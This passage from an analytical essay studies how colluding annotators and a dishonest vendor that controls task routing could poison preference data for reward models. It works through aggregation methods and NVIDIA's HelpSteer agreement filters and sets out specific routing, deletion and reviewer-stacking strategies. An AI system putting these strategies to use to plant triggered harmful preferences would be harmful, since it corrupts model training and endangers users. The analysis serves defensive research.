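If the vendor fills only two of the three places with colluders, an honest annotator may vote for the right answer. With estimated accuracies of 91% for each colluder and 90% for the honest annotator, and π still at 0.5, the score for the wrong answer is 0.5 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.1, or 0.0414. The score for the right answer is 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.9, or 0.0036. The wrong answer therefore wins, with an estimated probability of 92%. The honest annotator would need an estimated accuracy of just over 99% to outweigh the two colluders.

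If the client instead buys a fourth vote on an item that already has three from colluders, and the fourth vote is honest, the probability of the wrong label falls only from 99.9% to 99.1%.

Repeated dissent can also lower the honest annotator's score. Suppose the vendor assigns one honest annotator all 100 targeted items, along with 900 ordinary ones. This person is right on 90 of the targeted items and mistakenly agrees with the colluders on the other ten. Scored against the winning labels, they get credit for 810 ordinary items and those ten mistakes, so their estimated accuracy falls to 82%. On items where this person dissents, the probability of the wrong label then rises from 92% to about 96%. If the vendor instead spreads the targeted items over 100 honest annotators, each loses credit for at most one item in a thousand, so their scores hardly change.

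As under majority voting, the dissenting vote still makes the disagreement visible to a client that keeps individual votes.

Dissent also reduces an item's influence on training in Huang and colleagues' scheme. With reliability scores of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.90, a two-to-one vote gives a consistency score of about 0.08, compared with 1 for a unanimous vote. If λ is 1, the training weight drops from 0.88 to 0.54. But the formula never gives a weight below 0.5, so an honest dissenter reduces the false label's influence by less than half.

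### Experiments on real votes

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, tested Dawid-Skene by adding simulated malicious annotators to three sets of real votes:

- Duchenne Smile asks whether a smile in a photograph is genuine. It has 17,729 votes from 64 people on 2,134 photographs, or about eight per photograph.
- Product asks whether two descriptions refer to the same product. It has 24,945 votes from 176 people on 8,315 pairs, or three per pair.
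- Sentiment asks whether a tweet about a company is positive. It has 20,000 votes from 85 people on 1,000 tweets, or 20 per tweet.

In the main experiment, each malicious annotator received as many randomly selected items as the average honest annotator had labelled. All the honest votes stayed in place. The attacker knew those votes and the aggregation method, so it could have the malicious annotators agree with the honest ones where a label was hard to overturn and lie where it was vulnerable.

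With 27% malicious annotators, the attack changed nearly half of the Duchenne Smile labels. In a separate test, two malicious annotators changed more than 10% of the labels with 250 votes each, although this was fewer than the average honest annotator cast. On Sentiment, which has 20 honest votes per tweet, the attack changed at most about 2% of labels. These figures count labels that differed from Dawid-Skene's result before the attack. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, so the figures don't directly measure added errors.

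Miao and colleagues also found that when 5% of annotators were malicious, the disguised attackers' reliability estimates were high compared with those of honest annotators on all three datasets. Attackers who always voted against the label that Dawid-Skene had inferred from the honest votes got very low scores, and those who voted at random scored around 0.5. The model could therefore detect crude sabotage, but it gave high scores to attackers who were honest on some items and lied on others.

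In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) let the malicious annotators choose which items to label as well as their answers. They used four datasets. In temp, annotators judge the order of events in a text, and in rte, they judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sentiment and ER are the Sentiment and Product datasets from the earlier study. The attacker did not know which aggregation method the client used, so planned the attack against a substitute method.

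The researchers ran the resulting votes through eight aggregation methods: Dawid-Skene, ZenCrowd, majority voting, weighted majority voting, GLAD, KOS, VI-BP and CATD. ZenCrowd is a simplified Dawid-Skene with one accuracy figure per annotator. An attack counted as successful on an item if the aggregated label was correct before it and wrong afterwards. This measures damage better than the number of changed labels does.

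Attacks planned against Dawid-Skene or ZenCrowd also worked well against the other methods. The table gives the attacks' average success rates and the results of a separate test in which two malicious annotators answered ten gold items.

| Dataset | Honest votes per item | Correct labels overturned | Malicious annotators' accuracy on gold items | Honest annotators' accuracy on gold items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
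| Temp | 10 | 26.25% | 0.754 | 0.840 |
| rte | 10 | 41.06% | 0.741 | 0.835 |
| sentiment | 20 | 11.08% | 0.869 | 0.795 |
| ER | 3 | 55.34% | 0.905 | 0.786 |

The malicious annotators made up only 2.76% to 6.17% of the workforce in the success-rate tests, which works out to five people in each dataset. But each of them labelled half of all the items, so together they cast about 11% of the votes on sentiment, 20% on Temp and rte, and 45% on ER. On ER, each labelled about 29 times as many items as the average honest annotator, a workload that a client could easily notice.

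Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude from the gold items that their malicious annotators showed "even higher abilities" than honest ones on average. The averages over the four datasets are almost identical, at 81.7% for malicious annotators and 81.4% for honest ones. The malicious annotators did better on sentiment and ER but about nine percentage points worse on Temp and rte. With ten gold items, a nine-point gap is less than one extra mistake, so a client could easily miss it.

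The gold results also qualify Miao and colleagues' finding that Dawid-Skene rates annotators who follow their attack strategy highly. In the later study, such annotators scored much lower than honest ones on gold items. The results differ because Dawid-Skene compares votes with labels that the attackers helped choose, while the attackers can't change the answers to gold items.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, found a similar pattern with numerical scores instead of labels. The attacker chose which items to corrupt, but honest annotators remained the majority on every item. When 20% of annotators were malicious, the malicious annotators had more influence than the honest ones under two reliability-weighting methods. They gained this influence by voting much like the majority on items they had little chance of changing.

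### What changes when routing removes the honest votes

In all three studies, the malicious annotators added their votes to honest ones, so they had to look for items where honest people disagreed or few had voted, and build credibility by agreeing with the majority elsewhere. They had little chance of changing the label of an item with 20 consistent honest votes.

Someone who controls the queue can pick items by their trigger, even if the items are easy to label correctly, and keep honest annotators away from them. The colluders don't need to know how anyone else voted. Always giving the wrong answer worked badly in the experiments because honest votes exposed it, but it works on routed items because they have no honest votes. The success rates above are therefore poor estimates of how well routing would work, since they measure a harder attack in which the attacker had to overcome existing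 honest votes.

Routing also undermines the defences that Fang and colleagues tested. The first sorts the scores on an item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. The second removes the annotators whose absence would change the results most. Both reduced the damage in their experiments but remained vulnerable when many annotators were malicious. If three colluders supply every vote on an item and give the same answer, every group average equals that answer. Removing any one of them leaves the result unchanged, so the second defence would measure no influence from any of them on that item.

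## What no aggregation method can recover

If colluders cast every vote on an item, no method that uses only votes can reliably find the right label. Reweighting the votes doesn't help, because none of them is an honest judgement of the item.

### Three votes that carry no information

In the forged doctor's note example, suppose the three colluders vote for answer B because their standing rule is to prefer whichever answer complies. They would vote B whether or not it was better, so the chance of seeing three votes for B is 100% either way. By Bayes' rule,

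P(A is right, given three votes for B) = π × 1 / (π × 1 + (1 − π) × 1) = π

where π is again the share of items on which A is right. The client knows no more about this item than it did before paying for the votes. Dawid-Skene, by contrast, gave B a probability of 99.9% on the same votes.

Colluders might work out the right answer to each item and vote for the other one. Their votes would then depend on the truth, and a client who knew the scheme could reverse them. But three colluders who know that A is better cast the same votes as three honest annotators who think B is better. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) defines an aggregation model as a function that takes the votes and returns a probability for each label. The same votes always produce the same probabilities, so a method that gives B a high probability when the annotators are honest must also do so when they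 are colluding.

The client can't solve this by distrusting unanimous votes. In the earlier example of 25,000 items with 250 targeted, three honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time will also agree on about 12,870 of the ordinary items, and 12,672 of those labels will be correct. Rejecting every unanimous label would discard more than 50 correct labels for each targeted item caught.

Votes on other items can help only if they reveal who is dishonest. If the colluders label ordinary items carefully, their votes on those items look like anyone else's. Even if the client identifies the colluders, discarding their votes leaves the targeted items with no label.

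### Two results about dishonest annotators

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) formally proves part of this argument for items with two possible labels and adversaries who can collude, see every honest vote and answer however they like. Where the right label is a matter of opinion, the paper defines it as the majority view of the population. Under that definition, which suits preference labels, votes are evidence of the right label only if they come from people who represent that population.

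Their Lemma 13 covers the case where honest annotators never make mistakes, each item gets at most r honest votes (with r > 1), and more than r adversaries give the wrong label on every item. Majority voting then gets every item wrong. So does expectation-maximisation, the two-step procedure that fits the Dawid-Skene model, if its initial labels come from the majority vote. For example, with three honest annotators and four adversaries per item, the initial labels are all wrong. The adversaries match those labels better than the honest annotators do, so later rounds keep the wrong labels.

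The lemma covers two methods and needs adversaries who outnumber the honest annotators on every item. Theorem 14 covers many more methods and needs no such majority. Let k be the number of adversaries. For any set of items, count the honest annotators who labelled at least one item in it. Among all the sets for which this count is k or less, take the largest. The adversaries then have a strategy that causes at least

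L = ½ × (number of items in that set)

wrong labels, whichever rule the client uses.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Honest annotators are always right, which makes the client's job easier.
- The bound is for the worst case. For each rule, there is some set of true labels that produces at least L errors, but other sets may produce fewer.
- The rule treats annotators and items symmetrically. If the client shuffles the annotators' names, the labels stay the same, and if it shuffles the items, the labels move with them. Such a rule can't give special trust to a particular person or treat an item differently because of what it contains.

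In the proof, each adversary copies one honest annotator's votes on items outside the chosen set and reverses that annotator's votes on items inside it. The simplest case has one honest annotator, one adversary and two items, with only item 2 in the chosen set.

| True labels of items 1 and 2 | Honest annotator's votes | Adversary's votes |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | A, A | A, B |
| A, B | A, B | A, A |

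In both rows, the client sees one annotator who voted A, A and another who voted A, B. A symmetric rule therefore gives item 2 the same label in both cases, and that label is wrong in one of them. With a larger set, the errors in the two cases add up to the number of items in the set, so the rule mislabels at least half of them in at least one case.

For some task assignments, this strategy also makes the k adversaries indistinguishable from k honest annotators. Even if the client knows how many adversaries there are, it has a 50% chance of throwing out the honest group instead.

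When every item gets honest votes, the guaranteed damage can be small. If there are k adversaries and each item has exactly r honest votes, Jagabathula and colleagues show that the bound is at least half of k/r, with k/r rounded down. For 50 adversaries, that is eight wrong labels with three honest votes per item, or five wrong labels with five honest votes.

Fully routed items have no honest labellers, so they add nothing to the count, and the set can include all of them, however small k is. With 250 such items, L is at least 125. But the adversaries in the proof only copy or reverse honest votes, so they would cast no votes on these items. For these items, the theorem shows only that nobody can reliably label an item without information about it.

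In a routing attack, the colluders' votes on these items leave the client worse off than no votes would. If the 250 items came back blank and the client tossed a coin for each, it would get about 125 right, whereas accepting the colluders' unanimous votes gets all 250 wrong.

### Reputation based on conflicts

Jagabathula and colleagues also propose two ways to find adversaries from their votes. Both penalise annotators for voting on items that received conflicting votes.

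The first method, soft penalty, divides one penalty point equally among the annotators who voted for one label and another point equally among those who voted for the other. On a two-to-one split, each member of the majority gets half a point and the dissenter gets a full point. An annotator's score is their average penalty over the conflicts they took part in, and a high score suggests unreliability.

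Unanimous items don't count, because they give no basis for telling one voter from another. A colluder whose targeted items are all fully routed is therefore scored entirely on ordinary work. Including unanimous items, as the researchers do in part of their analysis, would let the false labels improve the colluders' averages, because each voter on a unanimous three-vote item would get a third of a point, less than anyone gets on a split item.

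If the vendor leaves one place on each targeted item for an honest annotator, those items do create conflicts, but soft penalty gives the honest annotator a higher penalty than the colluders. Suppose an honest annotator and a colluder each label 900 ordinary items and 100 targeted ones, and everyone is right 90% of the time when voting honestly. Each would have about 243 conflicts on ordinary items, with an average penalty of two-thirds of a point. On about 90 of the targeted items, the honest annotator dissents from two colluders and gets a full point, while each colluder gets half a point. Averaged over all conflicts, the penalty is 0.76 for the honest annotator and 0.62 for the colluder.

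The second method, hard penalty, can do better. For each item on which annotators disagree, it gives a full penalty point to one annotator on each side, choosing them to spread the points as evenly as possible across the workforce. It then adds up each annotator's points instead of averaging them. To label an item, it compares the two annotators it penalised there and accepts the vote of the one with the lower total.

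Suppose two colluders label all 250 targeted items, and the vendor assigns a different honest annotator to the third place on each. If honest annotators never make mistakes, these are the only items with conflicting labels. The two colluders split the 250 points for the wrong side and get 125 each, while each honest annotator gets one. Hard penalty therefore gives the correct label on all 250 items, even though the majority was wrong on each.

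The vendor can defeat this scoring method by putting the same honest annotator on all 250 items. That person gets 250 points, twice as many as either colluder, and the wrong label wins every time. The vendor can also spread the false votes among 50 colluders, so that each gets only about five points from targeted items. If honest annotators are 90% accurate, their ordinary mistakes create about 6,700 further conflicts and bring the average to roughly 14 points per person in a workforce of 1,000, so an extra five points would be easy to miss.

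Theorem 17 limits how many wrong labels k adversaries can cause under hard penalty. When honest annotators are always right, the limit is found by matching each item to one of its honest voters, spreading the items as evenly as possible. It equals the total number of items matched to the 2k honest annotators with the most matches. With 25,000 items, 998 honest annotators and two colluders, nobody is matched to more than 26 items if the matching is as even as those numbers allow, so the limit is 104 wrong labels. With 50 colluders and 950 honest annotators, the limit is 2,700, which is too high to be useful for a set of 250 targeted items.

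The theorem also assumes that every item gets at least one correct vote from an honest annotator. Full routing violates this assumption on every targeted item, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply. The votes on those items don't conflict, which leaves the method with no disagreement to penalize and no other label to choose.

Conflict-based reputation is still useful against careless annotators. On five sets of real votes, removing up to ten people with the highest hard penalties improved the accuracy of six aggregation methods by an average of 9.8%. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried every number of removals from one to ten and reported the best result. Unlike colluders who label ordinary items carefully, many of the people the two penalty methods removed had given nearly every item the same label or voted without regard to the truth.

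### Methods that rely on random assignment

Other robust methods make different assumptions about annotators, but they usually assume that the attacker doesn't control assignment. In *Adversarial Task Allocation*, Hajaj and Vorobeychik (2017) observe that earlier work on adversarial annotators mainly studied how to estimate labels when assignment was random or fixed from outside. In their own model, an attacker disables or corrupts one worker, but only after the client has assigned the tasks.

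*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) has the client draw a random regular assignment graph before anyone starts work, so that every item gets the same number of votes and every annotator gets the same number of items. Its algorithm repeatedly updates its estimates of labels and reliability, as Dawid-Skene does. In large projects that meet the paper's conditions, the upper bound on the algorithm's error rate falls exponentially as the number of votes per item grows.

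Standard aggregation methods assume that each annotator's accuracy is the same on every item and that average accuracy is above 50%. Without the second assumption, a crowd that is always wrong would look the same as a crowd that is always right when the true labels are reversed. Targeted routing can make every annotator wrong on 1% of the items while average accuracy over the whole project stays high.

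The error limit is also an average over items. If all 250 targeted labels are wrong and the other 24,750 are right, the average error is only 1%. Under random assignment, a low average is reassuring about any particular item because nobody has chosen which ones will fail, but routing lets the attacker choose them. When an honest annotator also votes on a targeted item, the algorithm can give that person's vote more weight if their record elsewhere is much better than the colluders' records. Colluders can make this unlikely by working carefully on ordinary items.

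*Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), which compares annotators' answers to reward effort, says that random assignment helps rule out strategies in which people collude on some tasks but not others. This reason for randomising applies directly here.

**Robust matrix completion.** Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, estimate accuracy from how often pairs of annotators agree. With two possible labels, let s = 2a − 1, where a is an annotator's accuracy. For two honest annotators i and j, the expected agreement rate satisfies

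2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = s_i × s_j

For example, two annotators who are right 90% and 80% of the time have s values (2 × accuracy − 1) of 0.8 and 0.6. They agree on 74% of items, and 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, which is the product of their s values. Given agreement rates for enough pairs, the software can solve for each annotator's s. To limit the influence of adversaries, it discards the F highest and F lowest values whenever it updates an estimate, where F is the assumed maximum number of adversaries among any annotator's partners.

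Ma and Olshevsky's method recovers the honest annotators' accuracies only if the network of comparisons is "2F + 1-robust", meaning that for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group has a member with 2F + 1 or more links outside its own group. Random assignment helps by spreading the adversaries evenly through the network. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that the method could then tolerate about 16% adversaries even in a workforce as large as the world's population. Their paper leaves partly random assignment to future work. In their simulations, the most damaging adversaries occupied central positions in the network and coordinated closely, and someone who controls assignment can arrange both.

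An aggregation method could help against partial routing, where only some of an item's annotators are colluders. If it discards the colluders' suspiciously high agreement with one another, it can stop a lone colluder with an inflated accuracy score from outvoting two honest annotators. It wouldn't recover the correct label from two colluders and one honest annotator if all three are equally accurate on ordinary work. On a fully routed item, even a perfect estimate of every honest annotator's accuracy wouldn't help, because none of them voted.

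**Detecting large numbers of adversaries.** *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) also uses agreement rates, but sorts annotators into two groups. The client then assumes that the honest group is either the larger one or the one containing an annotator it trusts. With two possible labels, the method needs at least five honest annotators whose patterns of error differ, so with a trusted annotator it could in principle work even when most annotators are adversaries.

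How often the adversaries lie matters more for routing. In tests on simulated votes, some adversaries imitated honest annotators on the items they weren't trying to corrupt. When they corrupted only a small share of the data, the software put all the annotators in one group and failed to detect them. In the running example, the colluders corrupt 1% of the items.

If the method identifies the colluders, it reduces their votes on each item to a single vote and combines that vote with those of the honest group. Honest votes can then decide the partially routed items. On a fully routed item, the colluders' combined vote is the only one left, so the useful output is the list of suspects, which the client can use to identify the labels to throw away.

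**Correcting for who was likely to vote.** Ueda and colleagues adapt a method from causal inference called inverse-propensity weighting. If e is the probability that a particular annotator labels a particular item, that annotator's vote gets a weight of

1 / e

The weight compensates for some people having little chance of voting. The weighted total for each label, averaged over many possible assignments, equals the number of votes that label would get if everyone labelled the item.

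Weighting each vote by the inverse of the annotator's chance of being assigned the item could be very effective against partial routing. Suppose the vendor fills two places on each targeted item with colluders drawn at random from a group of 50, and the third with one of 950 honest annotators. Each colluder has a 2/50 chance of getting the item, so each of their votes has a weight of 25. The honest annotator has a 1/950 chance, so the honest vote has a weight of 950 and outweighs the colluders' combined 50. If honest annotators are right 80% of the time, the client gets the correct label on 80% of the targeted items, whereas majority voting would get none of them right.

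The client needs to know the probabilities to calculate these weights, and a dishonest vendor won't disclose its real assignment rule. Ueda and colleagues estimate them from the record of who labelled what, using a technique that looks for simple patterns across annotators and items. The correction made aggregation more accurate in their tests with simulated colluders, especially at a middle setting of that technique. But those colluders labelled every item, which made them easier to detect than colluders with normal workloads would be.

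Full routing reduces every honest annotator's chance of voting, e, to zero. The correction divides by e, so it requires e to be above zero, a condition that Ueda and colleagues don't state. Under full routing, honest annotators cast no votes, so no weighting can recover them.

### Information from outside the votes

These limits apply to methods that use only the votes. A client can avoid them if it also knows something about the items or the annotators.

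Trusted labels are the most direct example. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a client that wants to pick the best items in a large collection, using ratings from a crowd in which most people may be dishonest. Honest raters tend to agree, so they form a large cluster, but dishonest raters can form equally large clusters. The client rates a small random sample of items itself and uses those ratings to find the honest cluster.

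The number of ratings the client must supply grows roughly as 1 / (β × ε²), where β is the share of items the client wants to select and ε is the acceptable loss in their average quality. It doesn't grow with the size of the collection. If β is one half and ε is 10%, the formula gives 200 ratings, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Such a small sample cannot protect targeted items because they are too rare. Suppose the client selects 12,500 of 25,000 items, and 250 of those selected are worthless. Average quality falls by only 2%. By the same formula, ruling out a loss of that size takes 5,000 ratings, a fifth of the collection. The guarantee also depends on assigning items to raters at random, which a vendor running the queue can prevent.

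A trusted label can still settle an individual item, however the colluders voted on it. To correct other items, the client must be able to link them to the one it checked, such as through a shared topic or the same group of annotators. Gold items are limited in a similar way, because those without the trigger measure only how well colluders do their ordinary work. The client therefore needs some gold items that contain the trigger.

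An item's content can also provide evidence about the correct label. Honest annotators may never have seen the request for a forged doctor's note, but they may have labelled requests for forged payslips and preferred the answers that declined. A model trained on those labels could predict that A is better and flag the unanimous vote for B. This works only if the same standard applies to both kinds of request. If the trigger is a topic with its own rules, and every item on that topic went to colluders, the model has no honest labels from which to learn those rules. It may also learn the false labels if the client trains it on them.

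Knowing that one annotator is honest breaks the symmetry in Theorem 14, because the client can treat that annotator's vote differently from everyone else's. But if the trusted annotator sees only ordinary items, careful colluders will agree with that annotator about as often as honest annotators do. The trusted annotator therefore has to vote on the targeted items, and a vendor that knows who the trusted annotator is can send those items to someone else.

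## Agreement filters in published preference datasets

Clients often discard some votes before combining the rest. An agreement filter discards votes, items or annotators that show too much disagreement. It is based on the assumption that annotators who disagree with the others are usually wrong. This assumption fails on a targeted item, because the colluders agree with one another and an honest annotator looks like the outlier.

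NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are useful examples because the company published both the data and its filtering rules. They illustrate a common design that a dishonest vendor could exploit, but nothing suggests that the vendors who worked on these datasets, or on any others discussed here, assigned items dishonestly.

### How NVIDIA filtered its votes

The first HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. For its successor, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) required at least three Scale AI annotators to rate each response on a five-point scale. If the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. The researchers kept only the three annotations that agreed most.

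Scale AI then had every annotation reviewed by at least two people, and removed annotations from people whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA later dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. Together, the two companies excluded about half of all annotations.

NVIDIA had good reason to pay for the filtering in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on HelpSteer2 and on the first HelpSteer, then tested both reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better answer. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, and the one trained on the first HelpSteer scored 66.1%. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so filtering doesn't explain the whole gain.

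*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons between pairs of responses. NVIDIA left assignment to its vendor, Scale AI, which it asked to send each pair to three to five annotators. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest votes on each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with no clear winner.

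Filtering can raise kappa without any annotator changing a vote, so a high kappa after filtering shows mainly that the filter removed disagreement. It is weak evidence that the remaining labels are right. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, a 2025 dataset, and attribute it partly to the removal of outlying votes and disputed samples. *The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review of data annotation, makes the broader criticism that projects can reach high agreement by removing people or labels that diverge. The review focuses on the loss of minority views, but the same practice also benefits colluders.

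### Working through the filter

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference use the same scale. A vote of −3 means that response 1 is much better, −2 that it is better and −1 that it is slightly better. Votes of 1, 2 and 3 mean that response 2 is slightly better, better and much better, respectively. The scale has no 0 because NVIDIA wanted annotators to choose. Annotators can select a separate option if neither response is valid.

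The filter keeps the three votes closest to one another and drops the item if they are more than two points apart. Otherwise, it averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. NVIDIA doesn't train reward models on items whose rounded average is 0.

Suppose response 1 declines to forge the doctor's note and response 2 forges it. Colluders always vote 3, and an honest annotator who judges correctly casts a negative vote.

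| Colluders' votes | Honest votes | Votes the filter keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | −2, −1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, the strongest possible false label |
| 3, 3 | 2, 1, −2 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, the strongest possible false label |
| 3, 3 | −1, −2, −2 | −1, −2, −2 | −2, the correct label |
| 3, 3 | −2 | None | Item dropped |
| 3 | −2, −2 | None | Item dropped |

In the first row, the filter discards both honest votes. A plain majority would also choose response 2, but the average of all five votes is 1.2, which rounds to "slightly better". The filter turns this into "much better". One of the training methods in HelpSteer2-Preference multiplies an item's contribution by the strength of the preference, so the false label would count three times as much. The three remaining votes also agree perfectly, which hides the two objections.

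In the second row, the two colluders decide the outcome because the honest annotators are split. Without the colluders, the three honest votes of 2, 1 and −2 would have spanned four points, and the filter would have dropped the item. But the colluders' votes are close to the honest vote of 2, so those three votes pass the filter. In the third row, the honest annotators agree, and the filter discards the colluders' votes instead.

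The filter can't remove an item that has five valid votes. At least three of them must favour the same response, and votes for the same response can't be more than two points apart on this scale, so the item passes even if all five people vote at random. Items with fewer valid votes can fail. An example in HelpSteer2-Preference has four votes, −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the item is dropped.

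With five votes, the filter picks the same response as a majority vote, except when two sets of three votes are equally close. It therefore offers no extra protection against three colluders.

The filter does help on items with three votes. Votes for different responses can pass the test only if they are all −1 or 1, and their average then rounds to 0. Each training label therefore comes from three people who preferred the same response, unless the item had fewer than three valid votes, as under 10% did in HelpSteer2-Preference. Two colluders who share an item with one honest annotator succeed only if that person makes a mistake. If honest annotators are right 80% of the time, the false label gets through on 20% of such items, whereas under majority voting it would get through on all of them.

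A vendor can overcome this by adding a third colluder. Under HelpSteer2's procedure, the vendor could wait to see whether it needs one. If two colluders rate a harmful response 4 out of 4 for helpfulness and an honest annotator rates it 1, the gap triggers two further ratings. The vendor can assign one of these to a third colluder, and the filter then keeps the three 4s.

### Using the filter to delete correct labels

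The last row of the table shows that one colluder can get an item dropped when it has only three votes. A single annotator had even more power in HelpSteer3-Preference, because Wang and colleagues removed every sample that anyone had marked as having no valid response. One colluder could therefore get an item removed no matter how many honest people voted on it.

An attacker could use deletion to save labour. Supplying all three votes on 250 items takes 750 votes. Supplying all three on only 50 items, and using one colluder to delete each of the other 200, takes 350. The client would have fewer false labels, but no correct labels about the trigger to contradict them.

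A client could notice this by comparing the data before and after filtering, but only if it receives the rejected items and groups them by subject. The spread test removed about 10% of items in HelpSteer2-Preference, so losing 80% of the items about one medicine would look strange.

### Removing honest dissenters

Some filters remove annotators as well as votes. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, had eight people label each post. The study found several prolific workers who were labelling at random or repeating a fixed pattern, despite having passed the platform's usual entry requirements. The researchers calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven, removed the labels of anyone below 25%, and had the affected posts labelled again.

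An agreement filter catches annotators who don't read the posts. But, as with reliability weighting, an honest annotator who often shares items with colluders will also look unreliable. Suppose honest annotators are right 80% of the time when choosing between two answers. Two of them agree on 68% of ordinary items, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. On a targeted item shared with two colluders, an honest annotator agrees with them only when mistaken, which is 20% of the time.

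In a hypothetical example, three people each label 60 ordinary items and 15 targeted ones. Two are colluders, and the vendor assigns the same honest annotator to work with them on every targeted item. The honest annotator's average agreement with others falls to about 58%, while each colluder's is about 66% because the two colluders always agree with each other on targeted items. A client that removes the people with the lowest agreement would remove the honest annotator first.

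Removing the dissenting annotator deletes the votes that could have exposed the attack and excludes someone who might have dissented again. Any replacement votes come from the same vendor's queue.

A lenient cutoff reduces the danger. On ordinary items with two possible answers, where most annotators are honest, someone who is right 80% of the time would match the majority of the other seven about 78% of the time. Colluders would have to form the majority on more than 90% of that person's items to push them below the 25% cutoff in *Brexit Means Brexit*. HelpSteer2's published description mentions consistently low agreement but gives no numerical cutoff.

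Removing annotators can change many labels even when everyone is honest. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, to measure how often annotators contradicted themselves, rather than each other, on similar prompts. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts, because those annotators tended to give lower harm ratings.

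Their measure wouldn't necessarily catch colluders either. A colluder who follows one standing rule for the trigger will be very consistent on that subject.

### Why the vendor's own reviewers are not an independent check

Two human reviews per annotation can catch careless work, but they protect much less against a dishonest vendor, which can choose the reviewers as well as the annotators.

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 potential reviewers, 50 of whom collude. If it draws two at random, the chance that both are colluders is about 0.25%. If it assigns reviews deliberately, both reviewers of every targeted item can be colluders. The attack then needs five people per item instead of three, or fewer if the same person may label one item and review another. A vendor that promotes people to reviewer for their high agreement scores might unknowingly promote colluders.

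A review also differs from a fresh judgement because the reviewer usually starts from an existing label. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test for AI systems used in recruitment, has one expert review every sample, a second handle difficult cases and a third settle disagreements, and describes this as escalation rather than three independent annotations. To measure quality independently, the project had two people label 760 records separately before a senior reviewer resolved their differences. This kind of check protects against routing only if the vendor can't choose the two people.

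Honest reviewers at the same vendor may also share errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction, and that checks based on agreement wouldn't remove the bias. They have not yet tested this hypothesis. If they are right, a second opinion from the same workforce is a weaker check than it seems, even without an attacker.

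Reviewers can check an annotator's reasons as well as the vote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of attention tests and human audits of written explanations for Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons. An auditor who works for the client could reject a bad reason even if three annotators gave it, but one chosen by the vendor could approve it.

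### Later filters and current use

NVIDIA's *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter rule to written feedback. The researchers used an AI model to turn annotators' comments into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer is accurate. They kept a criterion only if every other annotator of the response had raised a similar one. This left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million criteria, or 8%.

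Because everyone must agree, a single honest annotator can block a criterion that two colluders invented. If colluders write all the comments on a response, they can raise the same criterion and it will pass. The researchers accepted that the rule would lose many correct criteria, since they had plenty to start with. They also built PrincipleBench, a test for reward models, from labels that all three annotators agreed on. Full routing could therefore put false answers in the test as well as in the training data.

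*Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers preferences about text, images, audio and video, used a similar filter. It relied on a small group of PhD students and dropped 15% of its samples because the students couldn't agree on the better output. A small group that the researchers know personally is harder for an outsider to infiltrate than a vendor's workforce, but the filter would still accept false votes that matched.

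The filtered HelpSteer data is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 among the sources of an 82,000-pair training set for a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes another reward model that NVIDIA trained partly on HelpSteer3, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same training data. NVIDIA's training mix for its October 2026 models also includes newly collected preference data, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

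Other large developers' practices are harder to establish. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research showing that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. HelpSteer2, however, originally included only average scores but later added the individual annotations, which outsiders can search for patterns that don't show in an average.

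### How ordinary disagreement hides a false label

Honest annotators often disagree, which makes a wrong preference label harder to spot. *Diverging Preferences* counted pairs on which annotators favoured different responses, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences. Such disagreements made up 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, including the pairs NVIDIA had filtered out, and 39% in MultiPref, which has four votes per pair. Kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref.

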